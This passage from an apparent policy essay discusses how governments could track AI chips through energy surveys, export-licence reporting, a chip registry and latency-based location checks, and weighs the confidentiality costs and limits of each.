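The easiest improvement would be to add a question about AI chips to reporting that governments already require or plan. The proposed US energy survey would reach about 1,400 companies. If those companies also reported how many chips of each type they had, researchers wouldn't have to infer the counts from cooling equipment and opening dates. Owners already know these counts, so the main drawback would be reduced confidentiality.

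Chip counts reveal a company's capacity to its competitors, and publishing only totals doesn't always prevent this. A total for Tennessee would nearly reveal how many chips SpaceX has in Memphis. Statistical agencies usually withhold such figures, so the public might see only national totals, which would still be enough to calculate coverage for the United States. The EU publishes only totals and averages, but worries about confidentiality have still damaged its data.

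Export rules also produce useful data. Applicants for H200 licenses must report how many of the chips they have shipped to American customers and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The November rule extends license requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with American headquarters only if the exporter reports certain information. BIS could learn a good deal about American-owned compute in Southeast Asia from these reports, but US law generally keeps information from license applications confidential.

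Official estimates of the paperwork may be too low. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems very little time for an application that needs evidence about supply, a description of customer checks and a certificate from an independent laboratory.

Companies may also fear that their answers will be used against them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some past remote-access arrangements were legal. A cloud company might therefore hesitate to report how much compute it rented to Chinese customers in 2025. Companies might answer more honestly if a separate statistical agency collected the data and couldn't pass individual answers to export enforcers, but then enforcers couldn't use those answers to catch violators.

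A chip registry would go further by recording the owner and location of every AI chip and updating the record whenever someone sells or moves it. It would provide both the list of sites and the total, so nobody would have to estimate the coverage of registered chips. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, far fewer than the number of cars that governments register.

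A registry would miss smuggled chips and chips in countries that refused to take part. A threshold as low as 16 H100e would also bring in universities and small companies that pose little risk. If someone stole the data, they would know where the world's most valuable computing equipment is.

Location checks could catch owners who register a chip in one place and move it to another. The House committee supports the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

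maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

A response within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it can't reach machines that owners keep off the internet for security. Foreign buyers may also object to an American company or agency tracking their equipment, and might buy Chinese chips instead.

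Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company was renting it, so BIS would still need the cloud provider's customer records to enforce its new rule.
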